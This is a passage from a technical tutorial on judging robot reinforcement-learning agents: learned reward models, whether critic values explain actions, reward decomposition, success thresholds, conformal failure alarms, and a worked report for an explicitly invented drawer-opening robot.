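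Both similarity rewards were worse than no extra reward in Minigrid, a game of navigating through rooms, and in Crafter, a survival game. The differences in Montezuma's Revenge were tiny. Crafter is a doubtful case because the fixed instructions themselves hindered the agent. For instance, they didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacked.

In Crafter, the single-frame model had a precision of 0.98 on held-out examples, but its agents still did badly, partly because of the instructions. Huang and colleagues also point out that a learning agent reaches situations unlike the test examples, and false positives are more common there.

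Another experiment compared false positives with false negatives, using a simulated reward model that was otherwise perfect. One version left out some of the rewards for completed steps, while the other kept them all but added small one-off rewards at irrelevant places on the map. The added rewards did more damage. A plausible reason is that an agent keeps exploring when a reward is missing but may stay near an irrelevant place where it received a false one.

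Their fix gives a reward only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and subtracts from it the fraction of the time that the instruction passes that threshold anyway. This raised the single-frame agents' score in Minigrid from 12.4 to 37.5. In Crafter their score fell from 9.4 to 8.0, because survival there depends on repeating actions such as drinking water, and the subtraction reduces rewards that occur often.

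*CriticHack* also includes a similarity model, LIV, in the experiment with 24 noise inputs. In four stacking runs where the command specified a red cube and the decoy was blue, training on LIV cut correct stacks from 15–24 out of 64 to 2–6. Policies trained on true success made 51–63 correct stacks, but their similarity scores fell. With a near-red decoy, wrong-object stacks didn't increase in the same four LIV runs. The experiment had 20 training runs with learned rewards, or 29 results when each stacking run is counted once per decoy colour. This damage is common but not inevitable, since wrong-object failures clearly rose in 11 of the 29 results.

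### What current models have and haven't fixed

To address two of these weaknesses, Robometer is trained on videos that run partly backwards and videos paired with the wrong command. Liang and colleagues scored unseen demonstrations under every command in a sample of tasks, and Robometer separated matching from mismatched pairs more clearly than the other models did, but those commands came from different tasks. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot does the same action to another object in the scene. That may not fully solve the problem, since Huang and colleagues' 2024 models made mistakes on spoiled pairs similar to those they had already trained on.

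Partial matches also remain a problem. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, tested Robometer on a physical arm. In one failed attempt to pour out a cup, the cup's motion alone raised the score to 0.77, though a person had given the attempt a credit of 0.4. In a cup-stacking task, the score was about 0.5 before any cup had moved, because some cups were already stacked. Training on that score cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

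They then adapted Robometer with examples of failure from four sources: a robot arm guided by hand, a robot's own attempts, videos of people and simulation. Each source helped, raising average success after training on three tasks from 40% with the original Robometer to 60–73%, with 20 trials per task. Ten of the robot's own attempts per task improved the reward model, but twenty made it worse than the original, possibly because training also lasted longer.

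Reward models that ranked recorded episodes more accurately didn't reliably produce more successful robots. Across 15 combinations of reward model and task, the correlation between ranking accuracy and the trained robot's success was 0.40, which could easily be chance with so few cases. The ranking test did identify the worst combination, the original Robometer on cup stacking. The simulated failures were mostly missed grips, early releases and similar slips, so it's unclear whether examples like these would teach a model which drawer is the middle one.

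## Whether a value estimate explains what the agent did

Luo and colleagues' training runs showed that Robometer's reward caused extra wrong-object failures. Explaining a single movement is harder. If the arm reaches up at decision 12 while the value estimate is high, the estimate explains the movement only if it helped produce that movement. Whether it did depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

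### Agents that use the number and agents that don't

If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q, Q is part of the cause of what it does, but only the differences between actions matter. An arm that goes up because Q is 0.7 for the upper handle and 0.6 for the middle one would also go up if the values were 0.2 and 0.1. The gap of 0.1 explains the choice, not the level of 0.7 that a trace would show.

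An actor-critic agent may need its critic only during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as a learned measuring instrument. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it.

Van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020), in *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a justification, which is a reason for a decision that may have no connection to the agent's workings, from an interpretation, which should reflect how the agent arrived at the decision. A plot of a critic's value estimates next to an actor's movements is only a justification until somebody shows that the actor and the critic respond to the same things.

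### The coin and the wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The agents received only the pixels on the screen and no language command, so the experiment is about a goal set by the reward alone.

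In all 100,000 generated training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and competently navigated to the end of the level.

To find out what the critic had learned, researchers ran it on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The average value was much higher at the end of a level than at other stages, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Although coins were the only source of reward in training, the critic's estimate depended on whether the image came from the end of the level, where the coins used to be.

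The actor's behavior so far seems consistent with the critic's estimates, since the agent goes to the end of the level and the value is highest there. To separate the two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the value peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An actor that sought high values would have stayed there or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. If the cases are independent, the true rate of this behavior is very likely above 97%.

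This is strong evidence that the critic's value does not explain why this agent kept moving at the wall. The critic gave the wall a high value, the actor tended to move right, and the reward had been for the coin. The actor and critic shared the layers that process the image and were separate only after those layers, so sharing most of a network doesn't guarantee that the two will agree.

The result leaves much unsettled about other agents, and even about this one in familiar levels. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent had no experience of the space beyond the wall. In an ordinary level, moving right and going to the wall are the same thing, so the value would have predicted the agent's path well. The experiment also isn't evidence against using Q to explain agents that choose actions by Q. More varied training can change what the actor learns. When just 2% of the training levels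 had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more reliably.

The actor and critic of a drawer-opening robot could rely on different features in the same way. Suppose that in every training scene the middle drawer was the only one with a steel handle. The critic might learn to rely on the steel handle and the actor on the drawer's height. If someone then swapped the steel handle with one from another drawer, the value would be highest near that other drawer while the arm opened the middle one.

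### What actors and critics each represent

There is a more general reason to expect such splits. An actor and a critic need different information, as Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) show in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared agents whose actor and critic share one representation (the internal summary that a network computes from the image) with agents in which each has its own. For PPO agents on the suite of games that includes CoinRun, separation changed the information in the representations as follows:

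| What the representation helps one work out | Actor's own | Critic's own |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward is still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments were consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's representation specialises in information about actions, and the critic's in information about the level and how it unfolds.

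Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor only needs information about whether the current part is good, but the critic needs the number of parts left, because that determines the reward to come. In this example, the information a perfect critic requires isn't enough to choose the right action.

Similarly, in the earlier drawer robot example, the value was 0.81 under both commands when the gripper was halfway between the handles. A critic can therefore estimate the value exactly at that point without distinguishing "middle" from "upper", but the actor has to distinguish them to move the right way. An accurate value at that point is therefore no evidence that the command influenced the movement.

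The critic still affects the actor during training. In PPO with separate networks, the only link between the two is the advantage estimate, which the training algorithm computes from the critic's values. When Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an extra learning task, the agent's experience usually came to contain more information relevant to that task, but the actor did not become better at extracting value information from its observations. The critic had influenced which situations the agent encountered, apparently without transferring what it had learned to the actor. These results come from games and simulated control tasks without commands, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a robot that receives commands, though the assembly-line argument doesn't depend on them.

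### Splitting the value into parts

For an agent that does choose by Q, an observer may want to know what lies behind the gap between two actions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful types and train a separate Q for each. The agent takes the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a, c) = Q_task(s, a, c) + Q_language(s, a, c)

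Suppose the upper drawer sticks out and the arm can go round it on the left or the right to reach the middle handle:

| Movement | Task part | Language part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Right | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The task part is 0.05 higher for going right and the language part is 0.20 higher for going left, so the robot goes left. Without the language part, it would have gone right.

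A list of such differences is called a reward difference explanation. Long lists are hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If going left were also better by 0.08 for speed and worse by 0.04 for collisions, the disadvantages would total 0.09. The language part's advantage of 0.20 would be sufficient alone because it exceeds that total.

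The language part can determine which route the agent takes without the command affecting the choice. For example, the reward model may score the left-hand route higher just because the arm blocks less of the camera's view. If the language part is still 0.20 higher for the left-hand route when the command is "open the upper drawer", the drawer named in the command did not affect the difference.

When the language reward is the discounted change in a potential Φ, the language part is −Φ(s) for every action, as shown earlier, so the split can't show that the language reward influenced the choice. With Φ = 0.4, left has a total value of 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 and right has 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15, so the robot goes right, as it would with no language reward. A bar chart would show two large, equal language bars even though the language reward has no effect on the choice. If a trained agent's language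 bars differ between actions, the difference is an estimation error, which can still change the choice because the agent acts on its estimates.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found large differences of this kind in a simulated moon lander. Near the landing pad, the agent's choices should have depended mostly on avoiding a crash, but auxiliary rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad almost entirely determined them. Under exact potential-based shaping those rewards would have cancelled out, so either the lander used a different kind of shaping or the estimates were wrong. In both cases the chart showed something that the total Q would not have shown.

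The accuracy of the parts also depends on how they were trained. An older method called HRA trains each part as if the agent will always do what is best for that part. In a small grid world, this produced an agent that stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Stepping up to the treasure would have ended the episode, while the gold part predicted that the agent could still collect some gold elsewhere and the treasure part predicted that it could still collect the treasure. The sum of the parts therefore included both rewards, though the agent never went on to collect either.

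Another method, SARSA, learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including its random exploratory moves. The parts then include losses from mistakes that the finished agent no longer makes. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid both problems by updating every part with the same next action, the one with the highest total. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. There is no such proof for neural networks, but the parts were almost exactly right in the grid world.

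*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to actor-critic agents. It splits the critic's estimate into parts, which can help a designer find which reward the critic predicts badly. The parts explain a movement only if the critic's estimate explains it.

### Which outcomes the value stands for

A Q-value can be explained in terms of reward types or future states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that explain expected outcomes as states and ten that use rewards. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) give the basic argument for using states in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*

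In an example from Yau and colleagues, an agent can first go up or down. Either way, its next choice can earn a reward of 2 or 1. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, which is also the best achievable total. Someone who knows only that the value at the start is 2 can't tell whether the agent's estimate comes from going up or going down. Yau and colleagues conclude that when several policies are equally good, no method can recover the expected outcomes from the Q-values afterwards.

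If the language reward is faulty, the drawer robot's Q-value may not show whether it is likely to carry out the command. Suppose the command is to open the middle drawer, which earns a total reward of 1, but opening the upper drawer earns 0.7 and anything else earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, a Q-value of 0.63 could mean a 63% chance of opening the middle drawer or a 90% chance of opening the upper one.

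An observer could run the robot in a simulator many times and count what happens. But this shows what the robot does now, which can differ from the outcomes that its estimate was built on, for instance if it learned from old recordings. Yau and colleagues therefore record the expected outcomes during training, in what they call a belief map. For each state and action, the map H holds the expected discounted number of future visits to every state-action pair. In Q-learning, the two updates run side by side:

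Q(s_t, a_t) ← Q(s_t, a_t) + α [r_t + γ Q(s_(t+1), a*) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

H(s_t, a_t) ← H(s_t, a_t) + α [1_(s_t, a_t) + γ H(s_(t+1), a*) − H(s_t, a_t)]

Here a* is the action with the highest Q in the next state, and 1_(s_t, a_t) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The only difference is that Q adds up rewards and H adds up visits. If both start at zero, multiplying each visit count by its reward and summing always gives exactly Q. For the drawer robot, H would resolve the ambiguity by showing either 0.63 × 1 for the middle drawer or 0.9 × 0.7 for the upper one.

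One example is an agent that learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of recorded games. It was too quick to stop taking cards. Its map gave more weight to going bust than a well-trained agent's did, which explains its caution.

The exact match between H and Q holds only for tables. A neural network starts from random numbers, so the proof fails at its first step, although Yau and colleagues still got informative maps from networks. Mapping every possible state is also infeasible for a robot with cameras. Yau and colleagues suggest tracking a small set of meaningful concepts instead, which for our robot might be "middle drawer opens", "upper drawer opens" and "gripper slips". *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) presents a later method that predicts outcomes separately for each future time step, for both the chosen action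 and worse ones. An observer can then compare the outcomes that the agent's estimates imply for reaching up and for reaching towards the middle.

Van der Meer and colleagues tried a more direct approach with an actor-critic agent that does receive commands, such as to go to a green ball before a green box. They trained a simple classifier to identify the agent's current objective from its internal memory, and the classifier was consistently accurate. But the correct answers were derived from the command and the list of objects already visited, so they were the objectives the agent should have had at each moment. A classifier trained this way on a drawer robot could output "middle" in every episode where the command named the middle drawer, including those in which the arm went up.

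Even an accurate list of expected outcomes doesn't separate the aim from the side effects. A robot that opens the middle drawer often nudges another drawer too, so a belief map would probably list the nudge as an expected outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates the two by defining an outcome as intended if some alternative action would have been just as good, had that alternative been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For a robot pursuing "middle", pulling the upper handle would be just as good if it were guaranteed to open the middle drawer, but no better than before if it were only guaranteed to nudge another drawer.

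### Whether such displays help people

Researchers can also judge an explanation by what people can do with it. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking people to predict the agent's next action or identify its goal. Results so far are better for goals than for actions.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without AI training watched an agent play a simple tank game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent attacked one of the map's four quadrants. It chose by total Q, so a chart of its reward parts showed the numbers it had used. Some participants saw this chart, some saw heat maps of which features most affected the values, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Participants predicted each move before seeing any display for it, so a display could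 help only with later moves.

People who had seen both displays did significantly better than the control group when asked at the end to describe how the agent made decisions, but they were not consistently better at predicting those decisions. The accuracy of predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. On one decision, everyone who had seen only the reward chart was wrong. On three others, the group with both displays did worst and the control group did best, apparently because some people tried to take account of everything they had been shown.

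The reward chart revealed a flaw that was hard to notice otherwise. The agent's values included large penalties for damaging its allies, even for actions that attacked enemies, although the finished agent seemed never to attack an ally if it had another option. The penalties came from random moves the agent made while training with SARSA. Only eight participants noticed the flaw, and all had seen the chart.

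Marking each prediction only as right or wrong could hide a benefit, since a person may pick the action the agent rated a close second. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, re-analysed the tank data with partial credit for near misses and still found no significant difference between the groups. They also ran a new study in which 86 people predicted an agent's moves in a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares. Seven groups saw different combinations of charts showing the agent's scores for the squares, and an eighth saw no charts.

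People shown one combination of two charts did significantly worse on the first of four predictions, and no other difference was significant. Their guesses averaged 15 places below the agent's choice in its own ranking, compared with about 11 for people without charts. This is weak evidence that charts make predictions worse, because each group had only about 11 people. The results are also weak evidence that charts never help, since few people got any of the first three moves exactly right and nearly everyone got the last one, which left little room for a chart to make a difference.

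Identifying what an agent values seems to be easier. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities in a driving game and in Pacman. One driving agent got the most reward for speeding up, and another for staying in the right-hand lane. In both games, people who saw charts of the reward parts were better at identifying the agents' priorities. The agents used HRA, so the charts may not have matched the rewards the agents could actually expect, but they were evidently accurate enough to help people identify priorities.

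People can learn to predict actions from other kinds of explanation. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), written explanations from a language model made people significantly better at predicting an agent's next action, with no detectable difference in benefit compared with explanations by human experts. But good predictions don't prove that an explanation gives the right cause. Someone told that a robot always opens the upper drawer could predict its every movement correctly without knowing the reason for it.

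### The test an explanation should pass

An explanation of an action implies that changing the factor it names would have changed the action. An observer can check this by changing that factor, predicting the new action and running the agent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) repeats an old illustration of the idea. If Romeo is trying to reach Juliet, we can predict that he would climb a wall put between them or knock it down, whereas a wall would stop iron filings that a magnet is pulling.

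The CoinRun experiments fit this pattern:

| Explanation | Change | Predicted action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to the coin | Move the coin | Goes to the coin's new position | Generally went to the end of the level |
| The agent goes where the critic's value is highest | Make the end wall permeable | Stays at the wall or returns to it | Walked through, 114 times out of 114 |
| The agent moves right | Make the end wall permeable | Carries on to the right | Carried on, 114 times out of 114 |

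The explanation "the agent moves right" correctly predicted the agent's behavior in the test, and the rival explanation did not. This is better support than any number of ordinary levels could have given, because both explanations predict the same path in those levels.

For the robot that went left round the upper drawer, the test could go like this:

1. Write the explanation as a claim about one feature: "The arm went left because the language part was higher on the left."
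2. Write down the predicted change before running anything. If both language parts are set to 0.20, left has 0.70 and right has 0.75, so the arm should go right.
3. Restart the robot from the same state, make only that change, and run it several times. Run it just as often without the change, since it may sometimes go right anyway.
4. Change something the explanation says is irrelevant, such as the colour of the cabinet, and check that the arm still goes left.

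If the explanation names the output of a critic that the robot no longer uses, it fails without a single run.

Passing this test shows that the number influenced the movement. To show that the command did too, the observer also has to change the drawer's name in the command and check whether the language part changes. A robot might pass the first test but fail the second if the language part depends only on how much of the camera's view the arm blocks. The number would then influence the movement without being affected by the word "middle".

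A failed test rules out that the arm went left only because of the language part, but not that the language part contributed. Suppose left had 0.60 + 0.30 and right had 0.55 + 0.10, where the second number is the language part. Making the language parts equal would still leave left ahead by 0.05, so the arm would still go left. The language part widened left's lead but wasn't needed to decide the direction.

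The change should also keep the situation as ordinary as possible. Swapping two handles or naming another drawer is safer than blanking out the command, because a blank command may disrupt the robot just by being unusual.

Testing an explanation of how the robot acquired a habit requires a different intervention. "The robot reaches for the upper drawer because training rewarded it" is a claim about the past, so the test is to change the reward and retrain the robot. Luo and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared rewards, and their results support the claim for their robots, even though no reward model was choosing the movements.

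### What a value estimate can legitimately summarise

A critic can fail the intervention test and still be useful, because it is trained to predict reward rather than to explain movements. If it has passed the calibration checks described earlier, its estimate is a legitimate summary of the robot's prospects under its present policy. That single number combines the results of many similar episodes, so it reflects facts that a person watching the screen would miss, such as how often this gripper slips on this handle.

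In familiar situations, the estimate may also be a fair guide to where the agent is heading. On CoinRun levels like those in training, an observer who expected the agent to go where the critic's value was highest would have been right. The actors that Garcin and colleagues trained separately from their critics held 37% more information about future reward than shared representations did. An observer can reasonably use the value as a first guess at the agent's aim, provided they then run a test that can distinguish it from other possible aims.

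The estimates are also useful for finding faults, even when nobody knows why the agent moved left or right. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that one of their agents predicted large positive rewards from parts of the reward that could only give penalties. They traced this to the optimisation algorithm, which had produced small positive errors early in training that later updates amplified.

The critic's record during training can also suggest how a habit arose. If reaching up repeatedly led to higher returns than the critic predicted in scenes where the command named the middle drawer, training will have strengthened that movement, and the pattern would be visible in the training logs. A single episode supports weaker claims. If the gripper slips off the middle handle and a well-calibrated estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.2, an observer can say that the slip made success less likely for this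 robot. If the arm then turns to the upper drawer, the fall in value explains the turn only if changing the value would have changed the movement.

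## Reaching a verdict and reporting it

An observer usually decides whether an episode succeeded by comparing one number from its trace with a threshold. To judge whether the middle drawer ended up open, the observer should use the final score, because using the highest score could also pass an episode in which the robot opened the drawer and then knocked it shut.

### Setting the threshold

A low threshold accepts more failures, and a high one rejects more successes. If the score were a true probability of success p, the best threshold would follow from the costs of the two errors. Accepting costs (1 − p) × C_accept on average, where C_accept is the cost of accepting a failure. Rejecting costs p × C_reject, where C_reject is the cost of rejecting a success. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

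p > C_accept / (C_accept + C_reject)

If accepting a failure is four times as bad as rejecting a success, the threshold is 0.8. *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers* (2023) gives an example with a greater imbalance between the two errors, where the threshold is 0.95.

Most scores aren't true probabilities, so an observer can't just copy a threshold from another study. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), which tests yes/no questions on text tasks, the best threshold for the probability of "yes" ranged from 0.05 to 0.63, depending on the model and the dataset. The observer has to score some labelled episodes, count both kinds of error at each candidate threshold, and pick the threshold whose errors do the least harm overall. The observer then has to repeat the count on new episodes, because a threshold looks better than it is on the episodes used to choose it.

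Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, trained a robot arm partly on imagined attempts, which are videos from a model that predicts what the cameras would show. A vision-language model picked out the successes for training. Its direct yes/no answers were too generous, so they accepted a video only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 attempts that people had labelled:

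| | Direct yes/no | Probability of "yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Successes rejected | 7 | 12 |
| Failures accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |

The stricter rule was right 26 times and the direct answer 25 times, but they made different kinds of errors. With the stricter rule, the share of accepted attempts that were real successes rose from 65% to 83%, while the share of real successes that were accepted fell from 68% to 45%.

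That is a good trade for VLAW, which can generate 500 imagined attempts per task and so can lose many of the good ones, but a bad trade for someone estimating how often the robot succeeds. The robot actually succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts. The direct answer gives 23, because its errors happen to nearly cancel, and the stricter rule gives 12. The sample is also small, so with 2 of 18 failures accepted, the true rate of accepting failures could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

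An observer can also set two thresholds, one for "true" and a lower one for "false", as *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) does. A person can then look at the episodes that score in between. No threshold helps if the scores are in the wrong order, as they were for Robometer and the two drawers.

A threshold applies only to the version of the model it was set for, so *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tests retrained models with both the old threshold and a new one. It also notes that average error is a poor predictor of bad decisions. With a threshold of 0.8, a score that is 0.02 too high can turn a rejection into an acceptance if the correct score is 0.79, while an error of 0.3 doesn't change the decision if the correct score is 0.4.

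### Conformal calibration

Someone watching the robot live needs an alarm and would like to know how often it will go off falsely. Conformal calibration sets the alarm's threshold so that the false alarm rate has a known limit.

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, used it for policies that turn images and commands into movements. A small network takes the policy's internal features and produces a failure score s_t at each step. It learns from whole episodes labelled as successes or failures. In one version the score is a running sum, so it rises even in good episodes, and a fixed threshold would eventually go off in many of them. The threshold therefore has to change over time. A simplified procedure for our robot would be:

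1. Collect successful episodes that the detector hasn't trained on. Use some of them to compute the average score μ_t at each step.
2. In each of the remaining n episodes, find the largest amount by which the score exceeds μ_t at any step.
3. Choose α, the acceptable rate of false alarms. Sort the n excesses from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin h.
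4. In a new episode, raise the alarm the first time s_t exceeds μ_t + h.

With 39 episodes and α = 0.1, h is the 36th excess. If a new successful episode comes from the same source as those 39, its excess is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. Only four of those places are above h, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. With fewer than nine episodes, no margin can guarantee this rate. (SAFE's own margin also varies over time.)

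The guarantee covers only successful episodes. It doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, and even a detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it. Gu and colleagues describe an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence 1 − α", which is easy to misread as the probability that the episode failed. Suppose the robot succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes, α is 0.1, and the detector catches 60% of failures. There would be 8 false alarms and 12 correct ones, so 60% of the alarms would be correct, not 90%.

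The number of failures SAFE catches has to be measured separately. The running-sum version averaged an AUROC of 0.78 across four simulated benchmarks on tasks new to the detector, compared with 0.74 for the best competing method. On a physical arm with 13 tasks, its AUROC was 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new ones. The figures for familiar tasks are somewhat inflated because Gu and colleagues also used those episodes to tune the detector.

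In one of the simulators, successful episodes stop early and failed ones run to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would have scored perfectly. To rule out this shortcut, the researchers cut all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest for the comparison in simulation.

### When the guarantee lapses

The argument about the 40 places holds only if new episodes come from the same source as the calibration episodes. Episodes from new tasks don't, and Gu and colleagues found false alarm rates above α on three of five benchmarks.

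In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE with added clutter, different lighting and reworded commands. On a physical arm running the policy π0, SAFE detected failures with an average F1 of 0.41, while always answering "failure" would have scored 0.73. Adding episodes with distracting objects and paraphrased commands to SAFE's training and calibration data raised its F1 to 0.54. With another policy, π0-FAST, the same change raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always answering "failure". Wider calibration data helps, but they say it doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

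Retraining the agent also breaks the guarantee, since a new policy produces different episodes and so different scores. For SAFE, the internal features change too, so the detector also needs retraining. Reweighting old calibration data to match the new policy is possible in principle, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the necessary quantities are hard to compute in practice. Even without retraining, such guarantees don't strictly hold in use, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware and shifting sensors among the reasons. The simplest remedy is usually to collect a few dozen new successful episodes for calibration.

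### How many episodes a verdict needs

A verdict on an agent is a rate, and a small sample leaves the rate uncertain even when nothing goes wrong. If the true rate of wrong-object failures is q, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 episodes without a wrong drawer, q is 4.9%, so the robot may still open the wrong drawer about once in 20 attempts. A single wrong drawer in 60 episodes raises the limit to 7.7%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 episodes with no wrong drawer.

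The episodes have to be independent, so sixty restarts from one position provide little evidence about other positions. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs, so Luo and colleagues resampled both runs and episodes to compute their intervals. They ran their physical trials in interleaved rounds, which keeps a gradual change in the equipment from favouring one policy.

If a reward model does the counting, the observer should correct for its errors. Suppose it accepts a share A of all episodes, a share S of true successes and a share F of failures. Then

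true success rate = (A − F) / (S − F)

With VLAW's stricter rule, S is 0.45 and F is 0.11. If the rule accepted 30% of a robot's episodes, the estimated success rate would be about 55%. S and F have to be measured on the same agent, because they can change with training.

### A complete report

Here is a report for the drawer robot. All the numbers are invented, as is the reward model.

| Item | Entry |
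|---|---|
| Agent | Version 7, simulated. An actor chooses the movements. The critic runs alongside for recording only. |
| Episodes | 60 starting positions, each used once per command: "open the middle drawer" and "open the upper drawer", in five wordings each. Both drawers shut at the start, gripper halfway between the handles. No human help. |
| Reward model | DrawerScore 2.1, progress from 0 to 1 |
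| Query style | Whole video in order, one frame per second, front camera as main view |
| Calibration of the score | A final score above 0.70 counts as success. On 100 fresh labelled episodes, this accepted 43 of 50 successes and 4 of 50 failures. |
| Value estimate | Critic version 7, task reward only, γ = 0.99. Over 20 states with 128 restarts each, 0.04 too high on average, but 0.18 too high with the gripper on the wrong handle. |
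| Scores when told "middle" | 0.71 under "middle", 0.32 under "upper" |
| Scores when told "upper" | 0.31 under "middle", 0.70 under "upper" |
| Contrast | 0.39, against 0.60 on reference episodes |
| Task state when told "middle" | 45 successes, 6 wrong-object failures, 9 other failures. Labels from final drawer positions (54 mm and 20 mm rules). |
| Task state when told "upper" | 44 successes, 5 wrong-object failures, 11 other failures. Same rules with the drawers exchanged. |
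| Wrong-object rate under "middle" | 10% (95% interval 5–20%). The upper drawer also opened more than 20 mm in 4 of the successes. |
| Intervention: change the drawer's name | The gripper touched the middle handle first in 52 of 60 episodes under "middle" and 9 of 60 under "upper". |
| Intervention: leave the upper drawer 30 mm open | Wrong-object failures under "middle" rose from 6 to 17 of 60. |
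| Intervention: switch off the critic | Identical movements in 20 of 20 runs |
| Verdict: does it fulfil "open the middle drawer"? | In 75% of episodes (95% interval 63–84%) |
| Verdict: can it still do so after grasping the wrong handle? | Rarely. It recovered in 77 of 640 restarts from five such states. A scripted controller succeeded from all five, so the limit is the robot's policy. |
| Verdict: is it pursuing the command? | Yes in most episodes, for these two commands and with both drawers shut. An open upper drawer often draws it away. |
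| Verdict: does the value estimate explain its movements? | No |
| Valid until | Any change to the agent, reward model, cameras or cabinet |

The wrong-object rate leaves out episodes where the robot opens both drawers, so the report gives their count separately, as Luo and colleagues do. They also repeated their analysis with every threshold from 5 to 40 mm for the other drawer, and a real report should include a similar check.

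The reward model accepted 40 of the 60 "middle" episodes, or 67%. With S = 0.86 and F = 0.08, the correction gives 75%, which matches the success rate calculated from the drawer positions. On a robot without position sensors, the corrected figure might be the only one available.

### When the signals disagree

In episode 23 of the same invented test, the robot was told to open the middle drawer. The final score was 0.81, well above the threshold, but the value estimate had dropped to 0.12 by decision 60. If the drawer had been safely open by then, with the reward due 15 steps later, the value should have been about 0.86.

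Averaging the two numbers would be meaningless, because one measures progress and the other forecasts reward. Whether the robot fulfilled the command depends on the drawer positions. The middle drawer was 61 mm open at decision 55, but the arm knocked it back to 31 mm at decision 58. It stayed there, so the episode is a failure.

The observer should still find out why the score was wrong. From decision 57 on, the forearm hid the drawer from the front camera. With the wrist camera as the main view, the final score fell to 0.38. The critic was roughly right, since the robot reopened the drawer in only 14 of 128 restarts from decision 60. The critic might be wrong in another episode, so this result is no reason to always trust it over the reward model.

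The other verdicts still hold even though the episode failed. The robot reached for the middle handle, and from the same starting position it reached for the upper one when told to. This is evidence that it was pursuing the command. It could still have reopened the drawer, though it rarely does.

On a physical robot, a person would have to check video from a camera that shows the drawer. If no camera shows it, the right entry is "unresolved". In their benchmark, Liang and colleagues similarly leave out any effect that they can't establish from any view.

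### Symptoms and likely causes

Several of these causes come from the survey by Liang and colleagues.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises steadily whatever happens | It follows the clock | Score a video in which no drawer moves |
| Scores are equal under both commands | The model doesn't connect the drawer's name to the drawer, or the view doesn't show the difference | Score reference episodes from a clear view |
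| The value falls while the task advances | The critic trained with a potential-based reward | Add the potential back |
| The score falls when the gripper backs off to try again | The model measures distance from the goal | Compare with the drawer's position |
| The score stays high as the drawer slides shut | The grades are too coarse, or something blocks the view | Use a finer score or another camera |
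| The predicted time remaining differs between identical scenes | The robot moved at a different speed or paused | Compare episodes run at the same speed |
| The value rises after retraining, with the drawers unchanged | The policy has improved, or the critic has become too optimistic | Restart from the same states |
| False alarms exceed α | The scenes, wording or agent have changed | Calibrate again on new successes |
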